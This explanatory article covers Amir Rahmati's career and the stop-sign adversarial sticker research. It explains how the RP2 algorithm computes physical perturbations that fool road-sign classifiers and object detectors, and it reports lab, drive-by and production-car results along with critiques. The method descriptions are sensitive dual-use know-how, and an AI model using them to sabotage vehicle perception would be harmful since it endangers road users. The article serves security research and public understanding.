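# Amir Rahmati and physical adversarial attacks on vision models

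## Amir Rahmati's career and the idea of a physical adversarial example

Amir Rahmati is a computer security researcher and assistant professor of computer science at Stony Brook University in New York, where he directs the Ethos Security and Privacy Lab. In his best-known work, he and eight co-authors put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and an image-recognition model that the team had trained labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would still have seen a stop sign with what looked like graffiti on it. The paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues), came out as a preprint in 2017 and appeared at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, in 2018.

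The stickered sign is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. In much of the early research on adversarial examples, researchers changed the pixel values of digital images and fed the results straight to the model. An attacker on the street usually can't access a car's camera feed and can only change what is in front of the camera. A physical adversarial example is a real object altered so that a model gives a wrong output for camera images of it.

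### From memory chips to machine learning

Rahmati started out in embedded systems, the small computers inside cards, tags and machines. His first well-known project dealt with contactless smartcards and RFID tags, which a reader can identify by radio at short range. These have no battery and run on power from the reader, so any clock on them stops when the reader moves away. A card without a clock cannot measure the time between queries, so an attacker can guess passwords at full speed.

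*TARDIS* (2012), by Rahmati, Salajegheh, Burleson and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, uses the card's own memory in place of a clock. The working memory on such chips, called SRAM, loses its contents gradually after the power fails. When power returns, software can check how much has decayed and work out whether a timer has run out. The timer is coarse, but it needs no special hardware and, depending on the chip, can measure outages from seconds to several hours.

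By 2013 Rahmati had moved to the University of Michigan and was third of seven authors on a paper about malware in hospitals. Many medical devices run ordinary operating systems and connect to networks, but Clark, Ransford and colleagues explained in *WattsUpDoc* that strict validation requirements make it very hard or expensive to put anti-virus software on them. WattsUpDoc monitors a device's power consumption from outside, without altering the device, and looks for changes that point to malware. One test machine was a pharmaceutical compounder, which mixes drugs, running Windows XP Embedded. The team wrote on the Secure Medicine blog (2013) that they had repeatedly infected such devices in a controlled lab. Two hospitals later agreed to try the system, and SC Magazine reported in *Hospitals testing AC monitoring platform to spot malware in medical devices* that it detected at least 94%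 of known malware.

Rahmati finished his doctorate at Michigan in 2017 under Atul Prakash, with a thesis on attacks and defenses that use the same memory decay as TARDIS. The stop-sign paper's nine authors include Prakash as well as Kevin Eykholt and Chaowei Xiao, who were both at Michigan then, so Rahmati probably joined the project through his doctoral group. The paper lists him at Samsung Research America and Stony Brook. He joined the Stony Brook faculty in 2018, though the University of Washington Tech Policy Lab's explainer, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules*, already placed him there in December 2017. His group, Ethos Lab, works on the security of machine learning, augmented reality and internet-connected household and industrial devices. Its funders include the research offices of the US Air Force and Navy as well as Meta, NVIDIA and IBM, according to Stony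 Brook University's *Amir Rahmati* page.

It is hard to say how much of the sticker work was Rahmati's own, so credit for the attack belongs to the group. He is fifth of the nine authors on the CVPR paper, which marks the first two, Eykholt and Ivan Evtimov, as equal contributors. The 2017 preprint listed its eight authors alphabetically, so his seventh place there doesn't indicate how much he contributed. *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), a December 2017 post on the Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) blog, describes the work and its extension to other models. It names Rahmati among the nine researchers behind the results, but he is not one of the post's four writers.

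### What an attack on a vision model consists of

The stop-sign paper attacked classifiers, which take a whole image and return one label for it, such as "stop sign". Object detection is harder because a detector must find each object in a scene, draw a box around it and label it. A car needs something like a detector because images of the road aren't already cropped to the sign.

In the usual notation, f is the classifier, x is an image and y is its correct label. The attacker changes some or all of the numbers in the image by adding a perturbation δ, which gives x′ = x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, so that f(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong label y*, so that f(x′) = y*. For example, getting a stop sign read as "speed limit 45" is a targeted attack, and is harder than getting it read as anything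 other than a stop sign because only one wrong label counts.

Without a limit on δ, the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the picture of a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign. Researchers therefore measure the size of the perturbation with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. The L1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. The L2 norm squares each change, sums the squares and takes the square root. The attacker looks for a perturbation with a small norm that still produces the wrong label.

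A small norm only roughly indicates that a change is hard to notice, and this matters a great deal for stickers. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Changing every number by 2 gives an L2 norm of about 111, and nobody would see the change. A small sticker that changes only 100 of the numbers, by 200 each, gives an L2 norm of 2,000, about eighteen times as large. Anyone can see the sticker, but a passerby who is used to vandalized signs may ignore it. Eykholt and colleagues relied on this when they shaped their perturbations to resemble graffiti. Physical perturbations have to be visible because a camera may not register the tiny changes that work on digital files.

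How the attacker finds δ depends on his access to the model. In a white-box attack, he has the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which changes to the image push the output toward the label he wants. In a black-box attack, he lacks this access but may still succeed through attack transfer, which Evtimov and colleagues describe as computing adversarial examples on a known model and then trying them on the unknown one. Perturbations that fool one model sometimes fool another, though usually less reliably.

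The stop-sign attack was white-box, and Eykholt and colleagues gave two reasons for that choice. They argued that an attacker could closely approximate a car's model by reverse engineering the vehicle, and that anyone building defenses has to know what a powerful attacker can do. The second reason seems right to me even if the first is doubtful, because a defense that works only while the attacker is ignorant of the model is weak. But any claim about real roads depends mostly on the first reason, which is a claim about car security that an experiment with stickers can't test.

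### Physical attacks before the stop sign

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. They found that changes too small for a person to see could make an image classifier give a wrong label, and that the same altered images often fooled other networks. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues then introduced the fast gradient method, which approximates how each pixel value affects the model's error and shifts every value slightly in the direction that increases the error. Their picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon is still the usual illustration.

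These attacks were entirely digital, and it was reasonable to doubt that they would work in the physical world. Printers reproduce colors imperfectly, and a camera sees an object from changing distances and in changing light. An attacker with a printed sticker therefore cannot control the exact pixel values that reach the model. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, a presentation of the team's work, describes this difficulty.

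Other researchers showed that adversarial examples work in the physical world before the stop-sign team did, though accounts of Rahmati's career sometimes credit that team with the first proof. The stop-sign paper itself describes the earlier attacks. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on paper, viewed the printouts through a smartphone camera and found that a classifier could still get them wrong. The same year Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition systems with perturbations printed on eyeglass frames. The glasses are a physical adversarial example because they are a real object that makes the model misidentify the wearer in a camera image.

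Anish Athalye and Ilya Sutskever improved on Kurakin's printouts with images that kept fooling the model through a range of simulated two-dimensional transformations. Athalye and colleagues then made 3D-printed objects. Eykholt and colleagues call these objects concurrent work, though people often list them among the forerunners of the stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues date the objects' appearance online to October 30, 2017, and the stop-sign preprint was in the news by early August.

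Earlier work still left the stop-sign team a substantial amount to do. Kurakin's attack altered a picture of an object, not the object itself. Sharif's altered a real object, but under stable conditions, with little variation in pose, lighting or distance from the camera. Athalye's 3D prints were small replicas. The stop-sign team took an existing full-size object, changed only its surface, and tested it from many distances and angles, including from a moving car. The description "one of the first" in UW Tech Policy Lab's *In London?* (2019) is about right.

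Even the stop sign example had been discussed some months before the preprint. A BBC article from April 2017 warned that a sticker could make a car see a stop sign as something completely different, and Luthair summarized the article in *Tiny Changes Can Cause An AI To Fail*, a post on the technology site Slashdot.

### Press coverage and the museum

Reporters picked up the preprint within days, and their main mistake was about what the team had fooled. The target was a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves on a public collection of road sign images, not a car. According to a news item from UC San Diego, they had looked for an existing classifier for US road signs and found none publicly available.

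Some news coverage did not make this clear. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* said the researchers had tricked "self-driving cars" in 100% of test cases. Car Throttle's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Fooled Into Dangerous Manoeuvres* went further, wrongly reporting that they had hacked into an unnamed manufacturer's driving software. Engadget's *You can confuse self-driving cars by altering street signs* (2017) did explain that an attacker would have to know how the car classifies what it sees. It also reported the team's suggestion that a car could check a sign against its context, since a stop sign on a highway makes little sense.

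*Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (Morris, 2017), published in Fortune, was probably the most careful of the general reports. Morris noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed and that the demonstration did not use a commercial system. He also quoted the team's statement that the attack would "most likely not work as-is" on existing self-driving cars. Other journalists could have found this caveat in the team's list of frequently asked questions.

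IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) also made clear that the classifier was the researchers' own, trained on only about 4,500 signs, and expected the ones in cars to be more robust. However, it mistakenly described "white box" access as the ability to show the model signs and see its output, which security researchers would call black-box access. This makes the attack sound easier than it was, because a car owner who can only hold signs up to the car would first have to build a good copy of its model. The article mentions that step but treats it as a fallback.

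The security writer Bruce Schneier posted the abstract under the title *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017). A reader named Sean Colbath objected that the title should have described researchers finding a way to fool a classifier they built themselves. He added that speed limit signs made up a quarter of the training data, so a misread sign was likely to be labeled as one. The first complaint is fair, and the second has some force, since a model biased toward speed limit signs is easier to fool with this particular attack. But a classifier with 91% accuracy on its test images does not call everything a speed limit sign. Another reader reported that his Tesla had displayed the right limit on a morning when ice completely covered the sign, and concluded that the car must remember where signs are.

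The picture of the stop sign spread more widely than the paper's caveats. In a policy report on attacks against AI, the Belfer Center (2019) at Harvard warned that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car see a stop sign as a green light. The stop-sign paper does not report this. Its target label was a speed limit, and a classifier's label does not by itself determine whether a car drives through a junction. O'Reilly's *Subtle, Specific, and Ever-Present*, a book chapter on AI security, calls the attack famous "by any measure" and also describes it as an attack on the AI systems in autonomous vehicles.

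By then the sign was in London. The Science Museum had asked to include it in the exhibition "Driverless: Who is in Control?", which was planned to run through October 2020, according to UW Security and Privacy Lab's *In London?* (2019). The museum's catalog entry, Science Museum Group's *US Stop Sign with adversarial examples*, lists the sign as aluminum and cardboard, 762 millimeters square and 2.9 kilograms, and credits the universities of Washington, Michigan and California, Berkeley, along with Stony Brook. Another entry, Science Museum Group's *Adversarial Stickers*, covers eight printed stickers by Rahmati's co-author Earlence Fernandes and colleagues. Rahmati's current biography at Stony Brook University describes the work as on "permanent display" at the museum, while Stony Brook University's *Amir Rahmati, PhD* (2021) described it as "currently on display". The catalog entry for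 the sign gives no display status, so it is safer to say only that the sign is in the collection.

Rahmati seems to have given no interviews and written no opinion pieces on AI risk or regulation. When the exhibition included the sticker work, Fernandes told the UW Tech Policy Lab that the team wanted to make self-driving systems safer by finding their security problems. He said that cars "see" so differently from people that hackers might find weaknesses there.

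## How the stop-sign stickers were computed and tested

The team computed the stickers with an algorithm called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. RP2 extends a standard attack on a single digital image so that one set of stickers keeps working as the camera moves.

### The attack on a single image

The attacker starts with a photo x of a stop sign, a classifier f and a target label y*, such as "speed limit 45". He looks for the perturbation δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

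λ‖δ‖p + J(f(x + δ), y*)

J is the loss, which measures how far the classifier's output is from the target label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label. J is then about 4.6 when "speed limit 45" has a probability of 1%, and about 0.2 when it has 80%. The other term, ‖δ‖p, is the size of the perturbation under a norm such as L1 or L2. The attacker chooses its weight, λ. A high λ gives a faint perturbation that may not fool the classifier, and a low λ gives a stronger one that people are more likely to notice.

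There is no formula for the best δ, so a computer approaches it in small steps. Evtimov explains in the lecture slides *Physical Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* that a function's gradient points in the direction in which the function increases fastest. To reduce the function, the computer moves δ slightly in the opposite direction and repeats. Engineers train neural networks the same way, except that they adjust the network instead of the image. Computing the gradient requires white-box access.

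### What RP2 adds

A perturbation computed this way fits one photo and may fail on the next. Eykholt and colleagues therefore minimized a longer sum:

λ‖M·δ‖p + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)]

The E stands for an average over many images xᵢ of the same sign. The team photographed the sign from different distances and angles, in different light, and looked for one perturbation with a low average loss across all the photos. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the stop-sign paper, used 34 photos for the poster attacks. The published version also uses synthetic variations, such as changes in brightness, to cover conditions missing from the photos.

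Tᵢ adjusts the perturbation's position and shape to match the sign in photo i. A stop sign and any sticker on it look narrower in a photo taken from the side, so Tᵢ makes the perturbation narrower too.

M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the classifier's input. Multiplying δ by M removes every change outside the chosen area. Digital attacks often alter the whole picture, but stickers on a sign can't change the background, and the background shifts as the car moves. The mask also sets the shape of the stickers.

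NPS is the non-printability score, which the team took from Sharif's work on adversarial eyeglasses. The score takes each color in the perturbation, multiplies that color's distances from all the colors a printer can reproduce, and adds up the products. If a color is printable, one of its distances is zero, so its product is zero. A color far from every printable color adds a large penalty, which pushes the search toward colors that the printer can reproduce.

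The team designed the mask to deal with the camera's failure to register very faint changes, which no term in the sum addresses. The mask either spread the perturbation over the whole sign or allowed large, obvious changes in a small area, disguised as vandalism so that the stickers would, in the preprint's words, "hide in the human psyche".

### Finding the right places on the sign

RP2 produced a faint discoloration across the sign when the mask covered the whole octagon. The team printed the result as a full-size poster, cut it out and laid it over a real stop sign. Stickers are more practical for an attacker because they need only an ordinary printer and leave most of the sign unchanged, but they have to change the model's label while covering a much smaller area.

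The first stickers spelled "LOVE HATE" in the style of graffiti. They worked less well than the poster, and Evtimov and colleagues suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that had little influence on the classifier. They ran RP2 twice with different norms to find the parts with more influence.

Changing one number in the image by 100 gives an L1 norm of 100, and so does changing 100 numbers by 1 each. Under the L2 norm, the single large change still measures 100, but the hundred small ones together measure only 10. A search that penalizes the L2 norm therefore tends to spread faint changes all over the sign. Spreading changes out doesn't reduce the L1 norm, so a search that penalizes the L1 norm concentrates them where they lower the loss most.

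The team first ran RP2 with the L1 norm and the octagonal mask, and the perturbation collected in a few small regions. They then drew rectangles over those regions and ran RP2 again with the L2 norm, allowing changes only inside the rectangles. For LISA-CNN, the smaller of the two sign classifiers attacked, the output was solid black and solid white blocks. Evtimov and colleagues attributed this to the small area, which forced the changes to be as large as possible. The design, which they called "camouflage abstract art", would probably look like strips of tape to most people.

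The team still had to adjust the stickers by hand. White printed on ordinary paper looked too dark in photos, so they switched to photo paper. When the software shrank photos to the classifier's input size, the stickers' edges blended into the surrounding red, so the team made all the stickers larger than RP2 had specified. They also widened the abstract stickers because these became too narrow in shrunken photos taken at steep angles. The success rates therefore reflect skilled manual adjustment as well as RP2, and some of the adjustments were made in response to problems found during testing.

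### The two road-sign classifiers

LISA-CNN is a small network with three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and a final layer that combines those patterns into a label. The researchers trained it on photos from LISA, a collection covering 47 types of US road sign. They kept the 17 types with the most examples, used at most 500 images of each, and resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels.

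The target label, "speed limit 45", accounts for only 141 of the 4,597 images in the training data, or 3%. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed to the many speed limit signs in that data, but was counting all speed limits together. A general bias toward speed limits might explain why a defaced stop sign gets some speed limit label, but it doesn't explain well why the label was "speed limit 45" in photo after photo.

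GTSRB-CNN, the second classifier, is a larger network trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 sign types. The team had no German stop sign to test, so it replaced the German stop signs in the data with American ones. Its test accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 91% for LISA-CNN. The team released both models and the attack code, and the models became standard targets in later attack studies, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023).

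### The lab test and the drive-by test

No accepted method existed for testing physical attacks, so the team designed a two-stage procedure. In the lab stage, a stationary camera photographed the sign from 15 positions. Five were 5 feet from the sign, at angles from 0 to 60 degrees. Three were at 10 feet, two each at 15 and 20 feet, and one each at 25, 30 and 40 feet. The team also photographed a clean sign from every position and excluded from the success rate any position where the classifier misclassified the clean sign, so that its ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as successful attacks.

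For the drive-by stage, the team mounted a smartphone in a car and filmed while driving toward the sign at 0 to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away. They filmed in a mostly empty parking lot, with a team member holding the sign. They then took every tenth frame from two videos, cropped each one to the sign by hand, a step that was later disputed, and gave the crop to the classifier.

Neither stage controlled the lighting, which varied between indoor light and daylight, and nothing blocked the camera's view of the sign.

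### Results

The table gives targeted success rates. The last two rows are for Inception-v3, a widely used classifier for everyday objects. The team attacked it to show that RP2 was not limited to road signs.

| Classifier | Altered object | Target label | Lab test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Stop sign, poster | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Stop sign, graffiti stickers | Speed limit 45 | 66.67% | not reported |
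| LISA-CNN | Stop sign, abstract stickers | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| LISA-CNN | Right turn sign, poster | Stop | 73.33% | not reported |
| GTSRB-CNN | Stop sign, abstract stickers | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Inception-v3 | Microwave, sticker | Phone | 90% | not reported |
| Inception-v3 | Coffee mug, sticker | Cash machine | 71.4% | not reported |

The decimal places make the lab figures look more precise than they are. For the graffiti stickers, LISA-CNN's top label was "speed limit 45" in 10 of the 15 positions, "stop" in four and "yield" in one. The targeted success rate is therefore 10/15, or 66.67%. The untargeted rate is 11/15, or 73.33%, because "yield" is also wrong. One more hit or miss would have changed either rate by almost seven percentage points. Even a perfect score leaves a good deal of uncertainty, because if the positions were independent trials, an attack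 that worked 82% of the time would still get 15 out of 15 in about one in twenty tests of 15 positions.

Four of the five misses with the graffiti stickers were at 5 feet, and the attack succeeded every time from 15 feet outward. The abstract stickers had a 100% success rate, but some of the successes at close range were narrow, as measured by the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to a label. At 5 feet, the target label, "speed limit 45", beat "stop" by only 0.37 to 0.31 at 45 degrees and 0.39 to 0.30 at 15 degrees. From 15 feet outward, the target label always had at least 0.67, and no other label had more than 0.14. The classifier's average confidence in "stop" for a clean sign was 0.968.

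The drive-by failures also happened close to the sign, with both classifiers reading the stickered sign correctly when the car was within about 5 feet. Evtimov and colleagues argued that the attack is still serious because a car that recognizes a stop sign only at that distance can't stop in time. They put the minimum stopping distance at about 5 feet at 10 mph and 45 feet at 30 mph, so the argument seems sound except at very low speeds. The rates of 84.8% and 87.5% need some caution because neighboring frames of one video are nearly the same picture, so the number of frames is a poor guide to the amount of evidence.

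GTSRB-CNN was more accurate on ordinary signs, but its errors on the stickered sign were more confident. It gave "speed limit 80" a probability of 0.99 when the camera faced the sign directly at 25, 30 and 40 feet. The effect of camera angle was inconsistent. At 15 feet, the classifier was 98% confident in the wrong label when the camera faced the sign directly and 90% confident in "stop" when the camera moved 15 degrees to the side, but at 20 feet the same move made almost no difference. A passing car would see the sign from many such positions, and 15 photos are too few to show how often the label would change back to "stop".

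The right turn sign gave the weakest poster result. The team restricted the changes to the arrow and raised λ to keep them faint, so the arrow looked faded. LISA-CNN never labeled the altered sign correctly, but its top label was "stop" in only 11 of 15 positions, and never with a confidence above 0.52. At 5 feet and 30 degrees, "stop" and "yield" tied at 0.13 after rounding, and this counted as a success.

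Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues list the results for the household objects at each position in *Supplemental material of "Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification"*. Inception-v3 labeled the microwave a phone in nine of ten photos, taken from 2 to 20 feet away. It labeled the coffee mug a cash machine in 10 of 14 photos, taken from 8 to 32 inches away, and a pitcher in the other four, all taken from 24 inches or more. The attack on the mug weakened with distance, the reverse of what happened with the stop sign, so the results for a road sign at 40 feet are of little use for predicting how attacks on other objects will perform.

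### What the team left open

Eykholt and colleagues tested only white-box attacks on classifiers. They did not attack the rest of a car's driving system, and the preprint left object detectors to future work. Evtimov and colleagues assumed that passersby would take the stickers for ordinary vandalism. They did not test this, but suggested user studies to check it.

They also did not know whether stickers computed on one model would work on another in the physical world, but there is now some evidence that they can. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé computed RP2 patches on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN and tried them on four newer networks. Each network classified at least 96% of clean images correctly, but only 44% to 67% of patched ones. The researchers then stuck two printed bars on a real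 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances, the farthest about 15 feet. With standard training, the four networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. Adding guidance from written descriptions of the signs during training raised this to 12.

These results are untargeted, and the bars covered about 19% of the sign. Covering that much of a sign could cause errors even without optimization. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) tested something close to this on LISA-CNN by digitally placing plain black or white rectangles on Street View images of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. They tried many sizes and positions and looked only at the classifier's outputs. For almost every combination of one or two rectangles, they found a placement that made the classifier misread all three signs.

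The result comes from only three images, but it suggests that LISA-CNN is fragile and that a patient attacker could fool it without RP2. It doesn't explain the stop-sign result, though. Etim and Szefer accepted any wrong label and most often got "pedestrian crossing". Getting "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions is much harder, and the optimization was probably useful for that.

The preprint's main conclusion is that attackers can overcome physical noise, meaning all the variation in distance, angle, light and printing that comes between a computed perturbation and the image a classifier receives. Some researchers had argued that this noise would destroy adversarial perturbations on road signs, which would have protected cars without any added defense. Evtimov and colleagues concluded that "defenses should not rely on any such physical limitations". Their small tests support this, because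 a few signs that keep fooling a classifier from many positions are enough to show that noise does not reliably protect it. The lab photos and parking-lot videos cannot establish how often such an attack would succeed against a car.

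## Attacks on object detectors and tests on production cars

The stickers had fooled two classifiers, but cars need object detectors, so it was still unclear whether the attack would work on a car. In 2017, four researchers at the University of Illinois argued that the stickers would fail against a detector. Rahmati and his co-authors then built a version of RP2 for detectors, which another group later tried on production cars.

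### The Illinois critique

Shortly before the stop-sign preprint came out, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that a perturbation works only from a small range of distances. If so, a car driving toward an altered sign would misread it in a few frames of video and read it correctly in the rest.

They computed perturbations for 100 photos of stop signs, targeting YOLO, a fast and popular detector. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. One of their attacks repeats the fast gradient method in small steps. At 0.5 meters, YOLO found 29% of the signs altered this way and 65% of the unaltered ones, a relative detection rate of 45%. At 1.5 meters, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, a relative rate of 96%. The perturbation had almost no effect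 at the longer distance, but YOLO also missed nearly three quarters of the unaltered signs there.

In another of Lu and colleagues' tests, however, the plain fast gradient method did more damage to a sign classifier at 1.5 meters than at 0.5, probably because its pattern was coarser. So distance doesn't always weaken a perturbation, and none of the attacks in the paper accounted for changes in distance. They asked whether anyone could build a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions, which RP2 was designed to do.

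In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) criticized the stickers directly in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN (which first proposes regions of the image and then labels them), on the stop-sign team's own photos and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photos, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates for the videos, only sample frames and links.

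Lu and colleagues blamed the stop-sign team's cropping. The classifiers received small cropped images, in which signs 10 and 40 feet away fill the same square and differ mainly in sharpness. Cropping also removes much of the effect of camera angle. A detector's own box is usually slightly off, so the stickers' position within it varies. The detector also sees the sign's surroundings, and YOLO bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, rather than 32 by 32, so the stickers may have to change more pixels.

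The argument about cropping was good, but the experiment was narrower than the paper's title. RP2 had computed those stickers for road-sign classifiers, so trying them on YOLO tested whether the attack transferred to a detector, and it did not. Stickers computed for a detector might still have worked. Lu and colleagues accepted this and claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical adversarial example that fools a detector.

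### Random crops and a first attack on detectors

In the CVPR version of their paper, Eykholt and colleagues responded to the cropping argument with another test that involved only classifiers. They cropped the images of the abstract stickers almost at random, keeping most of the sign in the picture. LISA-CNN then gave the target label 70% of the time on average, and GTSRB-CNN 60%, compared with 100% and 80% in the original lab test. LISA-CNN gave some wrong label 90% of the time, and GTSRB-CNN 100%. Careful cropping had therefore helped the targeted attack, but the stickers still worked without it.

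By December the critics had found an attack on detectors. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) searched for a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's highest stop-sign score, averaged over frames from 12 videos. All three of their designs reliably fooled the detector when inserted digitally into video. When they printed the designs and stuck them over a real sign, two fooled the detector only occasionally, and the third, which had a much more extreme pattern, did better. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign, as stickers are, mostly failed. They concluded that predicting bounding boxes gives detectors some natural protection.

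They also filmed an ordinary stop sign near the altered one. Faster R-CNN found the most extreme altered sign in 37% of frames and the ordinary sign in 74%, so that pattern clearly had an effect. With one of the weaker designs, the detector found the altered sign in 65% of frames and the ordinary one in 58%. The comparison is rough because the ordinary sign was 20 inches across and the altered one was 30. But without the ordinary sign, the 35% of frames in which the detector missed the altered sign would have looked like a partly successful attack.

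### How the team adapted RP2

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), presented at the security workshop WOOT, makes three changes to RP2. Rahmati is again fifth of nine authors.

The biggest change was to the loss. YOLO v2, the version they attacked, divides an image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes in all. For every box it estimates how likely the box is to contain an object, and how likely that object is to belong to each of 80 classes. The attacker has to keep the stop-sign probability below the detection threshold, 25% by default, in every one of these boxes. The new loss is therefore the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

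J_d = max P(s, b, "stop sign"), over all cells s and boxes b

Each step of the search lowers the confidence of whichever box currently has the highest. The attack is untargeted, and the team called it a disappearance attack.

The second change addressed the sign's position in the image. Early perturbations failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, where different grid cells handle it. The team therefore placed the sign at a random position and rotation in each round of the search. The classifier attack had relied on real photos for changes of angle, but synthetic changes made it easier to keep the perturbation lined up with the sign.

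The last change replaced the norm with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. If four pixels in a row of eight change by 100 and the other four stay the same, the L1 norm is 400 and the L2 norm is 200 however the four are arranged. The total variation is 700 if changed and unchanged pixels alternate, but only 100 if the four changed pixels are together at one end. Penalizing total variation therefore favors smooth patches over speckle. Eykholt and colleagues had found that pixelated perturbations worked less well, especially from far away.

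RP2 for detectors minimizes this sum, in which the mask M, the printability score NPS and the average over images work as before:

λ·TV(M·δ) + NPS + E[J_d(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), "stop sign")]

### Results without a baseline

The stickers were two rectangles, one near the top of the sign and one near the bottom. The team also made a poster that covered the whole sign. They filmed each attack, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector reported no stop sign. They used RP2 with access only to YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN figures measure how well the attacks transfer to another detector.

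| Detector | Altered sign | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The stickers did especially badly when the sign was partly out of the picture. The poster didn't have this problem, probably because some of its pattern was always in view.

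For the classifier tests, the team had filmed a clean sign from the car and checked that the classifier read it correctly in every frame. The WOOT paper reports no such baseline, so we don't know how many of these frames the detectors would have missed without the stickers. If YOLO v2 would have missed a clean sign in a hypothetical 15% of the outdoor frames, the stickers would account for only 48.5 of the 63.5 percentage points. Ordinary misses are unlikely to explain a rate of 85% on a full-size sign within 30 feet. They could explain much of the 18.9% for Faster R-CNN, since the team set that detector to report only objects with a confidence score of at least 80%.

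Eykholt and colleagues also tried a creation attack, which makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none. They optimized a sticker first to raise the detector's confidence that a box contains some object, and then to raise the probability that the object is a stop sign. They put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The team called these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack.

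### What the team claimed about real cars

The team's statements about cars became more careful over time. In the BAIR blog post of December 2017, Evtimov and colleagues wrote that a real autonomous vehicle approaching the stickered sign "would not see the STOP" and might crash at the intersection. They based this on videos in which the detectors found the sign only from about 3 to 4 feet away. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues said only that a car detecting the sign that late probably could not brake safely (*Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, 2017).

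In the WOOT paper, Eykholt and colleagues called the effect on a complete driving system "an important open question", because they had attacked the detector in isolation and had not tested what a car does with its output. They expected a real system to act on the majority of its predictions, although some production cars turned out to work differently. If a system did work that way, hiding the sign in 63.5% of frames might be enough to fool it.

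### Tests on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They did not identify the four but said they were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one recognized both, for a total of five pairs of car and sign.

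The researchers rebuilt three published attacks for hiding signs, including the detector version of RP2, and generated each one separately using YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Testing these on five pairs of car and sign gave 30 combinations. All were black-box attacks because manufacturers keep their models secret. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, and counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

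The cars recognized the unaltered signs every time. They also recognized the altered signs every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two combinations hid the sign in all three runs, so the attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%. The three original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attack transfer.

RP2 produced one of the two successes. Its stickers computed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs, but RP2 failed in its other nine combinations. One in ten is not so far below the 18.9% that the WOOT paper had reported for its stickers on Faster R-CNN outdoors. Another attack, FTE, raises the 51.6% average a lot. The FTE paper had reported 89.8% and a success against a production car, but FTE fooled none of these four cars. The comparison is also loose because the older figures are shares of video frames and the new ones are shares of drives.

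Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works half the time, since it would still fail all three one time in eight. But none of the 28 combinations succeeded, which is good evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to production cars, at least at 5 mph.

### Spatial memorization

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it has gone out of sight. They parked each car, put a sign in view for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every trial. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, because the car keeps the sign in memory until it passes the sign's position, however long that takes.

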